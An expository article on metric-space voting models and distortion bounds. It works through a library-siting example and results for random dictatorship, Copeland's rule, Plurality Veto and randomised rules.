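# Why metric-space models of voter preferences allow guarantees over alternatives that have not yet been proposed

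## What does it mean to judge a vote against options nobody has proposed?

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual preferences into a common decision. A metric-space model of voting represents every voter and every option as a point in one space, where the distance from a voter to an option measures how badly the option would suit that voter. An option can be anything the group might choose, such as a candidate, a policy or a plot of land. Since the space also has points for options that nobody has proposed, a theorist can compare today's decision with options that become available only later, or never, and can sometimes prove that the decision is worse by at most a fixed factor.

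Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, illustrate the setting with a town that wants to put a public library on a street. Every resident would like it close by, but only some plots are suitable. Suppose the street is a kilometre long and has five households, which live 3, 4, 4, 9 and 10 hundred metres from its western end. Two plots are for sale, West (at 0) and East (at 10). A third, Middle (at 5), will come on to the market next year, though nobody knows that yet. At 4 stands a church, which will never be for sale. The walking distances, in hundreds of metres, are these:

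| Site | Household at 3 | at 4 | at 4 | at 9 | at 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West (0) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| East (10) | 7 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Middle (5) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Church (4) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

### Distance, cost and distortion

A metric space is a set of points with a distance between every two of them. The distances are never negative, are the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from x to z is at most the distance from x to y plus the distance from y to z. For example, a detour past a neighbour's door never shortens a walk.

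The distance d(i, x) between voter i and option x is the voter's cost for that option, and a cost of zero means a perfect match. The social cost of an option is the sum over all n voters:

SC(x) = d(1, x) + d(2, x) + … + d(n, x)

The last column of the table gives these sums. Adding the distances assumes that one person's hundred metres counts as much as another's.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey by Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), describes voters and options as points in a space that may have many dimensions, for instance one for each political issue. The space therefore doesn't have to be a street, or even something that can be drawn.

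A voting rule, meaning a procedure that turns what voters report into a winner, seldom has these distances to work with. Feldman and colleagues sort procedures by how much each voter reports: a favourite only, a ranking of all the options, or an exact position. Most of the literature assumes rankings, known as ordinal information. One reason is that people can usually say which of two options they prefer more easily than they can put a number on either. Another reason is privacy. *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) gives the example of a new grocery store. The planner could compute every distance if customers shared their locations, but a ranking of the possible sites reveals much less about each customer.

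Rankings don't show how far each household lives from each site. If the town votes on West and East, three households prefer West and two prefer East, so a majority vote puts the library at West, even though the total walk is one and a half times as long as it would be to East. Now suppose the three western households lived at the end of the street, at 0. The total walk would be 19 to West and 31 to East, so the majority would have chosen the better site. All five rankings are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can distinguish them.

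Distortion measures the price of this ignorance. Write R for the voters' rankings, f(R) for the winner under rule f, and b for the option with the lowest social cost among those that serve as the standard of comparison. Then

distortion(f) = sup SC(f(R)) / SC(b)

where "sup", the supremum, stands for the worst case: the smallest number that the ratio never exceeds, whatever the voters, the options and the rankings, and whatever distances lie behind the rankings. The only restriction on those distances is that no voter ranks a farther option above a nearer one. A distortion of 1 would mean a perfect rule. In the library vote the ratio was 1.5, but with the same three-to-two majority it could come as close as one likes to 7/3, if the three western households lived just short of the halfway point and the other two lived right beside East. As Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting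 Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, stress, a rule with low distortion has to yield a nearly optimal winner in every metric space that fits the rankings, all at once. Whoever runs the vote never needs to find out which space is the true one.

The benchmark is the set from which b comes. It is normally the ballot, the finite list of options put to the voters, but it can also be every point of the space. If the ballot lists only one plot, that plot has a ratio of exactly 1 against the ballot, however remote it is, because there is no other option to compare it with. Its ratio against the whole space may be very large.

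### From Main Street to any metric space

The idea of treating preference as distance came from economics. Hotelling (1929), in *Stability in Competition*, imagined buyers spread evenly along a line, each of whom pays to carry purchases home. If one shop has already opened, a rival earns most by settling right beside it, on the side with more customers. Hotelling then compared the buyers' total transport cost with the lowest possible total, which would need shops at two places where nobody had opened one, a quarter of the way in from either end. With both shops at the centre, the buyers travel twice as far in total as they would with shops at those two places.

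Hotelling added that distance is "only a figurative term for a great congeries of qualities". The sourness of cider could take the place of position on a street, and several qualities together would give a space of three or more dimensions. Hotelling also applied the reasoning to politics and argued that the Republican and Democratic parties make their platforms as alike as they can for the same reason that the shops crowd together. Hinich and Munger (2012), in *The spatial model of Downs and Black*, credit Duncan Black (*The Theory of Committees and Elections*, 1958) and Anthony Downs (*An Economic Theory of Democracy*, 1957) with turning this into a theory of politics. The political scientists who followed them usually worked with a line or a plane with ordinary straight-line distances.

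In 2015 Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl, in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*, assumed only that voters and candidates lie in a metric space, without specifying its geometry. A voter's cost could therefore be the distance between the voter's beliefs and the candidate's, or the number of issues on which they disagree. Their results rely on the triangle inequality, which holds in every metric space.

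Assuming that voters and options lie in a metric space does not limit how people can vote. If they lie on a line, some combinations of rankings cannot occur, including the voting cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But Anshelevich and colleagues proved that any set of rankings can arise if the metric is arbitrary. They also proved that rankings almost never determine which option is best. Any option on the ballot could have the lowest social cost under some metric consistent with all the rankings, unless every voter ranks it below the same other option.

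Without a metric, a finite guarantee can be impossible. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for voters whose preferences need not come from a metric space, and found that the distortion of the Borda rule, a familiar points system, has no finite bound. Anshelevich and colleagues showed that in a metric space several rules have distortion of at most a small constant, regardless of how many voters or options there are.

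### A rule, a panel or a plot

Options that do not yet exist can enter this model in more than one way, so papers that report similar-looking numbers may guarantee quite different things. The guarantee depends on whether the town settles its voting rule, the panel that will decide, or the site itself before the options are known. A guarantee for a panel or a site holds only while the voters stay where they are, but a bound on a voting rule still holds after they move, because households rank the plots again from their new homes at the next vote.

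Suppose first that the town fixes only its voting rule. It resolves today to always decide by majority vote between pairs of plots, and leaves open which plots there will be. The definition of distortion takes the worst case over every possible ballot, so a bound proved today covers ballots that nobody has drawn up yet. When Middle comes up for sale, the town votes again. Middle beats West by five votes to none and East by three to two, and it has the lowest social cost of the three plots. This *fixed-rule promise* compares only the winner of the latest vote with the best plot on the current ballot. It does not cover a library that the town has already built at West, whose social cost is 30/13, or about 2.3, times that of the best plot on the new ballot.

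*Stay or Switch?* (Fujii, Oh and Sakaue, 2026) makes the guarantee for a fixed rule explicit. In its model, options arrive one at a time and can appear anywhere in the space, but earlier points cannot move. It compares each round's winner with the best option that has arrived so far. If voters rank all the options so far in each round, and the group can return to an option it once rejected, then rerunning an ordinary voting rule each round preserves the rule's usual bounds.

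Both conditions matter. If the town can only keep its present site or switch to the newest plot in each round, and asks households only about those two, the worst-case ratio under plain majority voting grows with every round. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) studies a similar process, in which the group must accept or refuse each new option immediately, and proves that the rules with the best guarantee for a single vote do not carry over directly.

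The town could instead settle who decides. It appoints a panel of three households in January, and the panel picks a site in June from the plots then for sale. Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024), in *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, analyse this arrangement for citizens' assemblies, whose members are drawn from the population by lot (sortition). They observe that the organisers typically know where the voters stand, through a set of relevant characteristics, but may not know the positions of the options. Their procedures for choosing a panel therefore use only the voters' positions. The panel then takes the option with the lowest total distance to its own members, and the analysis compares that option's total distance to the whole population with that of the best option available.

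The *early-panel promise* can be measured ex ante, as an average over the random draw of the panel, or ex post, for the worst panel that could be drawn. Suppose all three plots are for sale in June. Of the ten possible panels, seven would choose Middle, and the three that contain both eastern households would choose East. Ex ante, the average social cost is 15.1, which is 1.16 times the cost of Middle. Ex post, the ratio is 20/13, or about 1.54. Distortion would also take the worst case over all towns. The ex ante average holds the plots fixed, so it does not cover a landowner who learns who is on the panel before deciding which plot to offer.

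In the remaining case, the town buys a plot now, builds on it, and wants to know how much it could regret the purchase, whatever plots come up for sale later. This *early-choice promise* compares the chosen plot with every point in the space, including the church and each household's front door. The front door is the household's ideal point, the position where an option would require no walk from that household. The best point on the street is the church, with a social cost of 12. If the town buys West, its ratio is 30/12, or 2.5, although the same purchase scored 1.5 against the ballot. If it could have bought Middle, the ratio would have been 13/12, and no later plot could have reduced the households' total walk by more than one thirteenth.

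Feldman and colleagues note that research on siting facilities mostly lets the planner build at any point, so the planner's options are the same set as the benchmark. In a vote the two sets differ because the town can pick only from its ballot, and even a rule with low distortion can leave it with a poor option if everything on the ballot is poor.

The early-choice benchmark is arguably too strict in the library case, because the church is not for sale and a ratio of 2.5 therefore overstates what the town will have missed. But this benchmark never needs revising, whereas the ratio against the ballot can change when a plot is added or withdrawn. The minimum social cost of 12 can also be calculated without knowing the plots, because it depends only on where the five households live. By the triangle inequality, no site on or off this street can have a lower social cost for them.

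## What do the distances between voters say about an option before it exists?

At the best point on the street, the five households' distances to the library total 12, and no plot anywhere else could give a smaller total. The household at 3 and the one at 10 are 7 apart. Walking between them by way of the library is at least as long as walking directly, so their distances to the library add up to at least 7. By the same reasoning, the distances from a household at 4 and the one at 9 add up to at least 5. Wherever the library stands, these four distances therefore total at least 12, and the fifth household's distance can only add to that.

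### A new option is a list of costs

For the purpose of social cost, an option x amounts to a list of n numbers, one cost f(i) = d(i, x) for each voter i. The church, for example, is the list (1, 0, 0, 5, 6). Not every list is possible. Any two voters i and j form a triangle with x, and the triangle inequality applies to each of its three sides:

f(i) ≤ d(i, j) + f(j)

f(j) ≤ d(i, j) + f(i)

d(i, j) ≤ f(i) + f(j)

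The top two lines mean that the two costs differ by at most d(i, j), so all three fit into one expression, which must hold for every pair of voters:

|f(i) − f(j)| ≤ d(i, j) ≤ f(i) + f(j)

Conversely, any list of distances that passes this test for every pair of voters describes an option that could exist. Suppose we add a new point at those distances from the voters. Every triangle without the new point already satisfied the triangle inequality, and every triangle with it consists of the new point and two voters, so the test covers it.

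Mathematicians call such a list a Katětov function. Lyman (2025), in *Geometries for Groups*, gives the same inequalities and credits them to Katětov, who used them in 1988 to construct a metric space that contains a copy of every metric space up to a certain size. Mbombo and Pestov (2010), in *Subgroups of isometries of Urysohn-Katětov metric spaces of uncountable density*, state that a function is Katětov if and only if it gives the distances to some point in some larger metric space. According to *A Universal Separable Diversity* (2015), such a function describes "a potential one-point extension" of the space. These works are not about voting, but adding an option that nobody has proposed yet extends the space of voters by one point.

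The inequality |f(i) − f(j)| ≤ d(i, j) means that voters who are close together must be at similar distances from any option. The households at 3 and 4 are 1 apart, so no plot can be 2 away from one and 5 away from the other. The two households at 4 will be equally far from any plot that is ever proposed.

The inequality d(i, j) ≤ f(i) + f(j) means that voters who are far apart can't both have low costs for the same option. The households at 3 and 10 live 7 apart, so at least one of them will be 3.5 or more from any library. If the library is at one household's front door, that household's cost is zero and the other's is exactly 7. More generally, if any voter's cost is zero, the option is at that voter's ideal point, so every other voter's cost equals their distance from that voter.

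Together the inequalities also let the town put limits on missing answers. Suppose a new plot comes up and only two households have measured their walk to it. The walk is 2 for the household at 3 and 6 for the one at 10. Each household at 4 is 1 away from the household at 3, so its cost is between 1 and 3. The household at 9 is 1 away from the household at 10, so its cost is between 5 and 7. The social cost must therefore be between 15 and 21. The upper figure comes from a general method that Mbombo and Pestov call the Katětov extension. For each voter who hasn't answered, it adds each known answer to the distance between that voter and the person who gave it, then uses the smallest total as the voter's cost. They note that this gives the largest costs compatible with the known ones.

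Plots already for sale put no further restriction on the list, because the same recipe gives distances from the new point to West and East that fit with all the others. Two new options can also coexist if both their lists pass the test. The distance between their points can be set to the largest difference, across all voters, between a voter's two costs.

Researchers use this freedom to build worst cases by choosing the voters and then the most damaging lists of distances. In one proof, Caragiannis and colleagues use options at distance 3 from every member of a chosen group and 9 from everybody else. The inequalities require two members to be at most 6 apart, because their distances to the option add up to 6, and a member and an outsider to be at least 6 apart, because their distances differ by 6. If all voters are exactly 6 apart, an opponent can therefore add one such option for every possible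 group.

### A floor under the social cost

The pairing argument at the start of this section works for the street, but a more even-handed version gives a formula for any set of voters. Take the inequality f(i) + f(j) ≥ d(i, j) and add it up over all pairs. Each voter belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the left-hand side comes to (n − 1) × SC(x). Write P for the right-hand side, the total distance between all pairs of voters. Then for every option x, proposed or not,

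SC(x) ≥ P / (n − 1)

On the street P is 38, so the floor is 38/4, or 9.5, which is weaker than the 12 from pairing. For three voters who all live 2 apart, pairing is weaker. It uses just one pair and gives a floor of 2, while the sum over all three pairs gives 6/2, or 3.

Both calculations use the same method. Each pair of voters gets a nonnegative weight, with the weights on any one voter's pairs adding up to at most 1, and the weighted total of the distances is then a floor on social cost. Pairing puts a weight of 1 on separate pairs and 0 on the rest, while the formula puts 1/(n − 1) on every pair. Choosing the weights that give the highest floor is a linear program, meaning that its objective and constraints are all weighted sums. By linear programming duality, the highest floor equals the lowest social cost of any possible list. (Duality covers only the constraint f(i) + f(j) ≥ d(i,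 j), but a list with the lowest social cost also satisfies the other one. If f(i) exceeded f(j) by more than d(i, j), lowering it to f(j) + d(i, j) would reduce the social cost without violating any constraint.) The distances between voters therefore determine the lowest social cost that any conceivable option could have.

In geometry, a star connects a centre to every point in a set, and a matching divides the points into pairs. *The Geometric Maximum Traveling Salesman Problem* notes that the worst-case ratio between the lengths of the shortest star and the longest matching matters in several kinds of optimisation problem. For an even number of points in a plane with straight-line distances, Fekete and Meijer proved that the shortest star is at most 2/√3, or about 1.155, times as long as the longest matching. The length of the longest matching is therefore at least 86 per cent of the minimum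 total distance from any centre to the points.

### Why somebody's own position is never worse than twice the best

A floor on unknown options is useful if the group already has something that comes close to it. The voters' own positions do. Write v(i) for the ideal point of voter i. Its social cost is the sum of the distances from i to all the other voters. Adding these sums over all n voters counts every pair twice, which gives 2P, so the average social cost of an ideal point is 2P/n. The floor implies that P is at most (n − 1) × SC(x), and therefore

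average of SC(v(i)) ≤ (2/n) × (n − 1) × SC(x) = (2 − 2/n) × SC(x)

This holds for every x. If the town draws a household by lot and builds at its front door, the expected social cost is at most 2 − 2/n times that of any option anyone will ever propose. The best front door has a social cost no higher than the average, so the same bound holds for it without a lottery. On the street, the five front doors have social costs of 15, 12, 12, 17 and 20. Their average is 15.2, which is 1.6 times the floor of 9.5, matching 2 − 2/n for n = 5. The average is only 1.27 times the church's social cost, and the best front door is as good as the church because it's at the same spot.

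The lottery can be run without knowing any distances, and only the winner has to name an ideal point. Picking the best voter's position requires all the distances between voters, but none to any option.

Random dictatorship, also called randomized dictatorship, picks a voter at random and does what that voter wants. Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2020), in *Representative Committees of Peers*, cite its 2 − 2/n bound as a known result for general metric spaces. Anshelevich and Postl (2017), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, obtain a slightly sharper bound when every voter is at distance zero from some option on the ballot. If the least popular of the voters' first choices has g supporters, the bound is 2 − 2g/n. Three villages of 500 people each therefore have the same bound as three individuals, 4/3.

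#### The crossroads

Three households are each 100 metres from a crossroads, on different roads. The only route between them is through the crossroads, so any two are 200 metres apart. If a library is built at any household's front door, the three households' distances to it total 0 + 200 + 200 = 400 metres. At the crossroads, which nobody has proposed, the total would be 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 metres. The ratio is 4/3, which equals 2 − 2/3, so the bound is exact.

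The hub was already implicit in the three distances, without a map. The list (1, 1, 1) passes the test, since 1 − 1 ≤ 2 ≤ 1 + 1 for every pair. It is the only list that reaches the floor of 3 for the total cost, because reaching it requires every two costs to add up to exactly 2.

With n households on n roads, each front door has a social cost of 2(n − 1) and the hub has a social cost of n. The ratio is again 2 − 2/n, which is 1.5 for four households, 1.8 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. It approaches 2 without reaching it. All the front doors have the same social cost, so choosing one carefully is no better than drawing lots.

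The same pattern can arise without roads. Meir and colleagues study groups that decide a series of yes-or-no issues, and they define the distance between two people as the number of issues on which they disagree. Suppose three neighbours can have any combination of a fountain, a bench and a clock, and each wants a different one and nothing else. Any two of them disagree on two issues. Having none of the items differs from each neighbour's wishes on only one issue, so that option is the hub, although it is nobody's favourite. A separate majority vote on each item would produce this outcome.

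#### Good voters and unlucky draws

How bad a particular voter's position can be depends on that voter's own cost for x. Applying d(i, j) ≤ f(i) + f(j) to all the pairs that include voter i gives

SC(v(i)) ≤ SC(x) + (n − 2) × f(i)

If voter i is close to x, then voter i's ideal point is nearly as good as x for everybody. The voter nearest to x is at most SC(x)/n away from it, which again yields 2 − 2/n. Chakraborty, Das and Krauthgamer (2020), in *Approximating the Median under the Ulam Metric*, use this nearest-point argument to explain a folklore method for finding a string of letters that is as close as possible to a given set of strings, a problem in computational biology. The method returns the best string in the set, and its total distance is at most twice the optimum in every metric space. They identify the hub, where all the inputs are at some distance ℓ from the centre and 2ℓ from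 each other, as the case in which the argument is tight.

An unlucky draw can be much worse than the average. The same formula limits the social cost to n − 1 times the optimum, because no single voter's cost for x can exceed the total, and Meir and colleagues give an example that reaches this limit. Suppose ten people vote on one issue and nine of them say no. The outcome "no" has a social cost of 1 and "yes" has a social cost of 9. Following a randomly drawn voter gives an average social cost of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, or 2 − 2/10, but if the dissenter is drawn, the social cost is nine times the minimum. A deliberate choice could easily have done better here, since nine of the ten ideal points are optimal.

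#### Spaces with more structure

The crossroads example depends on measuring distance along roads. If three people live at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 2 and can walk straight across the fields, the centre is about 1.155 from each of them instead of 1, so its social cost is 3.46 and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.155.

Dumitrescu, Tóth and Xu (2008), in *On stars and Steiner stars. II*, study how large this ratio can get with straight-line distances. In the plane, choose the unit of length so that the voter nearest to the best point is at distance 1 from it, and let the voters' average distance from that point be 1 + δ. The total distance to the nearest voter's position is then at most (√2 + δ)/(1 + δ) times the minimum, and the average total distance over all voters' positions is at most (4/π + 2δ)/(1 + δ) times the minimum. As δ grows, the first bound falls and the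 second rises. They meet at a δ of about 0.141, where both are about 1.363, so the total distance to the best voter's position is never more than about 1.363 times the minimum. If many voters are spread evenly around a circle, the centre is the best point, and the ratio for any voter's position is close to 4/π, or about 1.273.

| Where voters and options can be | Worst ratio of the best voter's position to the best possible point |
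|---|---|
| On a line | 1 |
| In a plane, straight-line distances | between 1.273 and 1.363 |
| In three dimensions, straight-line distances | between 1.333 and 1.383 |
| In very many dimensions, straight-line distances | close to 1.414 |
| In any metric space | 2 − 2/n |

The line has a ratio of 1 because the middle voter's position always minimises the sum of distances. For the other rows, the town would have to be confident that its preferences have that geometry and that options nobody has thought of yet will fit it too. The figure 2 − 2/n requires only the triangle inequality.

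### What happens without the triangle inequality

Three friends are choosing a film. Each has a favourite, which costs that person 0 and the other two 2 apiece, so every favourite has a social cost of 4. If the costs are distances in a metric, the friends are 2 apart. By the triangle inequality, any film's costs to two of them must then add up to at least 2, so no fourth film can have a social cost below 3. Without the triangle inequality, a new film could cost each friend 0.01, and each favourite's social cost would be about 133 times as high as the new film's. This ratio has no upper limit, because the new film's costs could be arbitrarily close to 0.

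A milder violation does less harm. If distances obey the triangle inequality but people's annoyance grows with the square of the distance, the total annoyance at the crossroads is 0 + 4 + 4 = 8 for each front door and 3 for the hub. The ratio is 8/3, double the earlier 4/3. The square of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squares, so d(i, j) ≤ f(i) + f(j) becomes d(i, j) ≤ 2 × (f(i) + f(j)) for squared distances. This halves the floor and doubles the bound on the ratio. In general, if the inequality holds only up to some factor, the guarantee is worse by that factor.

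### What the inequalities leave open

The inequalities don't limit how bad a future option can be. Adding 100 to every entry of a possible list leaves the differences between voters unchanged and increases the sums, so the new list is also possible. For the church, this gives (101, 100, 100, 105, 106), a site some ten kilometres away with a social cost of 512. A town that buys nothing now and waits for next year's plots knows that its total walk will be at least 12, but has no upper bound on it. The guarantee limits how much the town can regret a choice it has made, but doesn't ensure that the next ballot will contain a decent option.

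The town does know that a site that is terrible for one household will be terrible for all of them. No two households live more than 7 apart, so a site at distance 100 from one is at least 93 from each of the others. Voters' distances to an option can differ by a large factor only if the option is fairly near at least one of them.

The 2 − 2/n bound also requires voters' ideal points to be available choices. This is a problem in the library example, where each voter's ideal site is their own home, which they don't want to sell. When ballots leave out ideal points, random dictatorship can only pick the drawn voter's favourite among the listed options. Anshelevich and Postl show that its expected total distance from the voters can be up to 3 − 2/n times that of the best option on the ballot.

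In some decisions, the voters' positions are automatically among the options. Anshelevich and Postl mention a committee that chooses one of its own members as leader, and researchers who vote on which of their own grant proposals should get funding. *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection (2025)* is about such elections, in which voters and candidates are the same people. A group drafting a policy can also adopt one member's position word for word, if that position is feasible. A larger panel can do better than a single random voter. In *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) analyse panels that may choose any point in a space, even if the space has infinitely many points.

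The bound also relies on everyone's distances being measured in the same unit. If one household's distances counted double in the social cost, the bound for a lottery with equal chances would rise from 2 − 2/n to 2 − 1/n.

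## What does a voting rule's guarantee cover when the best option is not on the ballot?

When the voters' positions are not available, the town has to choose among the plots on the ballot. The fixed-rule guarantee limits how much worse the winner can be than the best plot listed. The short proofs of such bounds show why a longer ballot need not weaken the guarantee, and why the guarantee does not cover plots left off the ballot.

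### A random voter's favourite

For random dictatorship, let x be the best option on the ballot, v the drawn voter and t(v) that voter's favourite among the listed options, which wins. Any other voter u could reach t(v) by way of x and v, so

d(u, t(v)) ≤ d(u, x) + d(x, v) + d(v, t(v))

Voter v likes t(v) at least as much as x, so the last leg is at most d(v, x), and therefore

d(u, t(v)) ≤ d(u, x) + 2 × d(v, x)

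The drawn voter's own cost is at most d(v, x). Adding up the costs of all n voters gives

SC(t(v)) ≤ SC(x) + 2 × (n − 1) × d(v, x)

The average of d(v, x) over all voters is SC(x)/n, so the winner's expected social cost is at most (3 − 2/n) × SC(x). This proof, by Ghasemi and colleagues, is shorter than the original by Anshelevich and Postl. If the drawn voter could have their ideal point, the last leg would have length zero, so the bound in that case was only 2 − 2/n.

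On the street, three households prefer West to East, so random dictatorship has an expected social cost of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26, or 1.3 times that of East. When Middle comes up for sale, it becomes the favourite of the three western households, and the expected cost falls to 15.8, or 1.22 times that of Middle. The bound for five voters is 2.6 in both votes. The proof uses only x and t(v), so the bound doesn't depend on how many other plots are on the ballot.

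A variation on the crossroads shows that the bound is exact. Suppose n households each live 100 metres from the crossroads on their own road, and each has a plot for sale almost 100 metres further out. The crossroads is for sale too. Every household slightly prefers its own outer plot, which is about 300 metres from everybody else. The total walk to any one of these plots is about 3n − 2 hundred metres, compared with n hundred metres to the crossroads, so the ratio is about 3 − 2/n whichever household is drawn. No rule that always elects some voter's favourite can guarantee a better ratio, because every favourite here gives the same total walk.

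### Rules without a lottery

A deterministic rule always returns the same winner for the same rankings. Suppose half the households prefer West, half prefer East, and the rule elects West. As in the arrangement that brought the three-to-two vote close to 7/3, West's supporters could live just short of the halfway point and East's right beside East. If the plots are 10 apart, the average walk is about 7.5 to West and 2.5 to East, a ratio of about 3. If the rule elects East instead, the mirror image of this street gives the same ratio. No deterministic rule can therefore have a distortion below 3, even with two options.

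A larger majority lowers the worst-case ratio of the winner's social cost to the loser's. Let a share p of the n voters prefer the winner to the other option, and let D be the distance between the two options. Each of the winner's supporters is at least D/2 from the loser, so the loser's social cost is at least p × n × D/2. Each remaining voter is at most D farther from the winner than from the loser. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + 2(1 − p)/p, or 2/p − 1. This bound is 3 for an even split, 7/3 for a three-to-two majority, 2 for a two-thirds majority and 1 if everybody agrees.

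The same formula explains the weakness of plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. The winner's supporters prefer it to every other option, so its ratio is at most 2/p − 1, where p is now its share of first places. With ten options on the ballot, that share can be barely more than a tenth, so the ratio can come close to 19. This happens if nine-tenths of the households live beside nine neighbouring plots and split their votes among them, while the rest live halfway to a remote tenth plot and slightly prefer it. Each additional plot put up for sale in the crowded neighbourhood can make the worst case worse.

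Other familiar rules have the same weakness. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, note that the distortion of plurality and of the Borda rule grows linearly with the number of voters or options, and that the distortion of the single transferable vote grows with the logarithm of the number of options. A town that wants one guarantee to hold for ballots of any length needs a rule whose distortion stays bounded as options are added.

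#### Copeland's rule

Copeland's rule holds a majority vote between every two options and elects the one that wins the most of these contests. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved in 2015 that its distortion is at most 5. One proof starts with the winner W and the best option X. If W beat X, the ratio is at most 3, by the formula for majorities. If X beat W, then, leaving ties aside, some option Y lost to W and beat X. Otherwise X would have beaten W and everything W beat, and so would have won more contests than W.

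So at least half the voters prefer W to Y, and at least half prefer Y to X. If the number of voters is even, we can divide them into pairs so that each pair has either one voter who prefers W to Y and another who prefers Y to X, or one voter who holds both preferences and another who may hold neither. In the first kind of pair, the voter who prefers Y to X is at least d(X, Y)/2 from X. The other voter is no farther from W than from Y, and so is at least (d(X, W) − d(X, Y))/2 from X. Their distances from X therefore add up to at least d(X, W)/2. In the second kind of pair, the voter who holds both preferences prefers W to X, so that voter's distance from X is at least d(X, W)/2.

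There are n/2 pairs, so SC(X) is at least n × d(X, W)/4. Moving from X to W costs no voter more than d(X, W), and therefore

SC(W) ≤ SC(X) + n × d(X, W) ≤ 5 × SC(X)

#### Plurality Veto

Five was the best known figure until 2019, when Kamesh Munagala and Kangning Wang found a rule with distortion 2 + √5, or about 4.24. Gkatzelis and colleagues then reached 3, which no deterministic rule can improve on. They proved that every ballot has an option W for which the voters can be matched one to one, possibly with themselves, so that each voter likes W at least as much as their partner's favourite. If voter v has partner u, and x is again the best option on the ballot, this gives

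d(v, W) ≤ d(v, t(u)) ≤ d(v, x) + d(x, u) + d(u, t(u)) ≤ d(v, x) + 2 × d(u, x)

Each voter appears once as v and once as u, so adding up these inequalities yields SC(W) ≤ 3 × SC(x).

Plurality Veto finds such an option without any search. *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2023) describes the rule. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Each voter in turn then removes one point from the option they like least among those that still have points. There are as many points as voters, so the last voter removes the last point, and the option that loses it wins.

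With all three plots on the ballot, Middle starts with three points, East with two and West with none. The two eastern households veto points from Middle, and the western households veto points from East as long as it has any. Middle wins whatever the order of the vetoes, because it can't run out of points before East does. The winner still has a point at every turn, so each voter likes it at least as much as the option they veto. The vetoes also produce the matching, which pairs each voter with the person whose first-place vote supplied the point they vetoed.

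Kizilkaya and Kempe consider the order of turns a fatal flaw in practice, because if two voters disagree about two options, whoever vetoes first gets their way. They propose a version in which everyone vetoes at once. Between time 0 and time 1, every voter lowers the score of their least favourite remaining option at a steady rate, and an option drops out if a voter still opposes it once its score has reached zero. The options left at the end tie, and each has a distortion of at most 3.

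The turn-by-turn version can never elect an option that nobody ranks first. In the example with the outer plots, it would not elect the crossroads, even though all but one household prefers the crossroads to any given outer plot. Copeland's rule has a weaker worst-case bound, but it would elect the crossroads, which has the lowest social cost.

### How much a lottery can gain

With two options and an even split, a coin toss has an expected ratio of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 in the worst case, and no other lottery does better. For some years, researchers conjectured that a randomised rule could achieve 2 on every ballot. Moses Charikar and Prasanna Ramakrishnan, and independently Haripriya Pulyassary and Chaitanya Swamy, disproved this, and the lower bound is now 2.1126.

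Progress on the upper bound was slow. The distortion of random dictatorship approaches 3 as the number of voters grows, and no randomised rule was known to stay a fixed amount below 3 until 2024, when Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu reached 2.753. In 2026, Cai and colleagues lowered the figure to 2.1248. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026), published in November, still lists that figure as the lowest in its table of known results.

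Cai and colleagues use a voting rule based on a game in which one player chooses a lottery over the options and the other chooses a single challenger. An option is drawn from the lottery, and a random voter picks whichever of the two they prefer. An optimal lottery wins at least half the time against every challenger. The voting rule draws its winner from this lottery and has distortion 3.

If the player with the lottery instead draws two options against the single challenger, the voter picks a favourite out of three. The best lottery changes, and a single draw from it has distortion 7/3. The organisers can compute this lottery if they know, for every three options, how many voters prefer each of them to the other two. Cai and colleagues generalised the game further by letting the challenger's chance of winning depend on a function they could choose, and looked for the function with the lowest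 distortion. The main ideas for their analysis came from OpenAI's models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Cai and colleagues also showed that no rule in this family can get below 2.1232, so closing the rest of the gap to 2.1126 will need a different kind of rule or a better lower bound.

A lottery over many plots may give some chance to a plot that most people find unacceptable. Seddighin and Seddighin proved that a lottery over just two options can have a distortion below 3 if the organisers choose the options and their probabilities well. Its distortion is at most 7/3 when half the voters share a favourite, and at most about 2.85 when a quarter do. For ballots without a popular option, their proof gives a margin below 3 that is far too small to matter in practice.

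### Ballots of unknown length

None of these constants depends on the number of options, which is essential if a town makes a promise before it knows how many plots there will be. Other assumptions about preferences don't give constants with this property. One common alternative uses no distances and gives each voter a total value of 1 to spread over the options on the ballot. Distortion is then the highest total value of any option divided by the total value of the winner.

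Suppose n voters choose among m options. A plurality winner is the favourite of at least n/m voters, each of whom values it at 1/m or more, so its total value is at least n/m². No option's total can exceed n, so the distortion is at most m². Anshelevich and colleagues give an example showing that no deterministic rule does substantially better.

In the example, each of m − 2 options is the favourite of an equal share of the voters. Two more options, B and C, are nobody's favourite, but half the voters rank B second and the other half rank C second. Suppose the rule elects A, one of the favourites, whose supporters rank C second. A's supporters may value every option equally, at 1/m, and everybody else may value A at zero. The voters who rank B second may value it at 1/2. A's total is then n/(m(m − 2)) and B's is at least n/4, so B's total is at least m(m − 2)/4 times A's. That is 20 times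 for ten options and 2,450 times for a hundred. Electing B or C would be no safer. Lotteries reduce the distortion a great deal, but even their distortion has to grow roughly with the square root of m.

The growth comes from requiring each voter's values to sum to 1. If a voter values a newly listed plot, their values for the old plots must fall, although nothing about those plots has changed. In a metric space, a household's walk to West is 3 however many plots are on the ballot.

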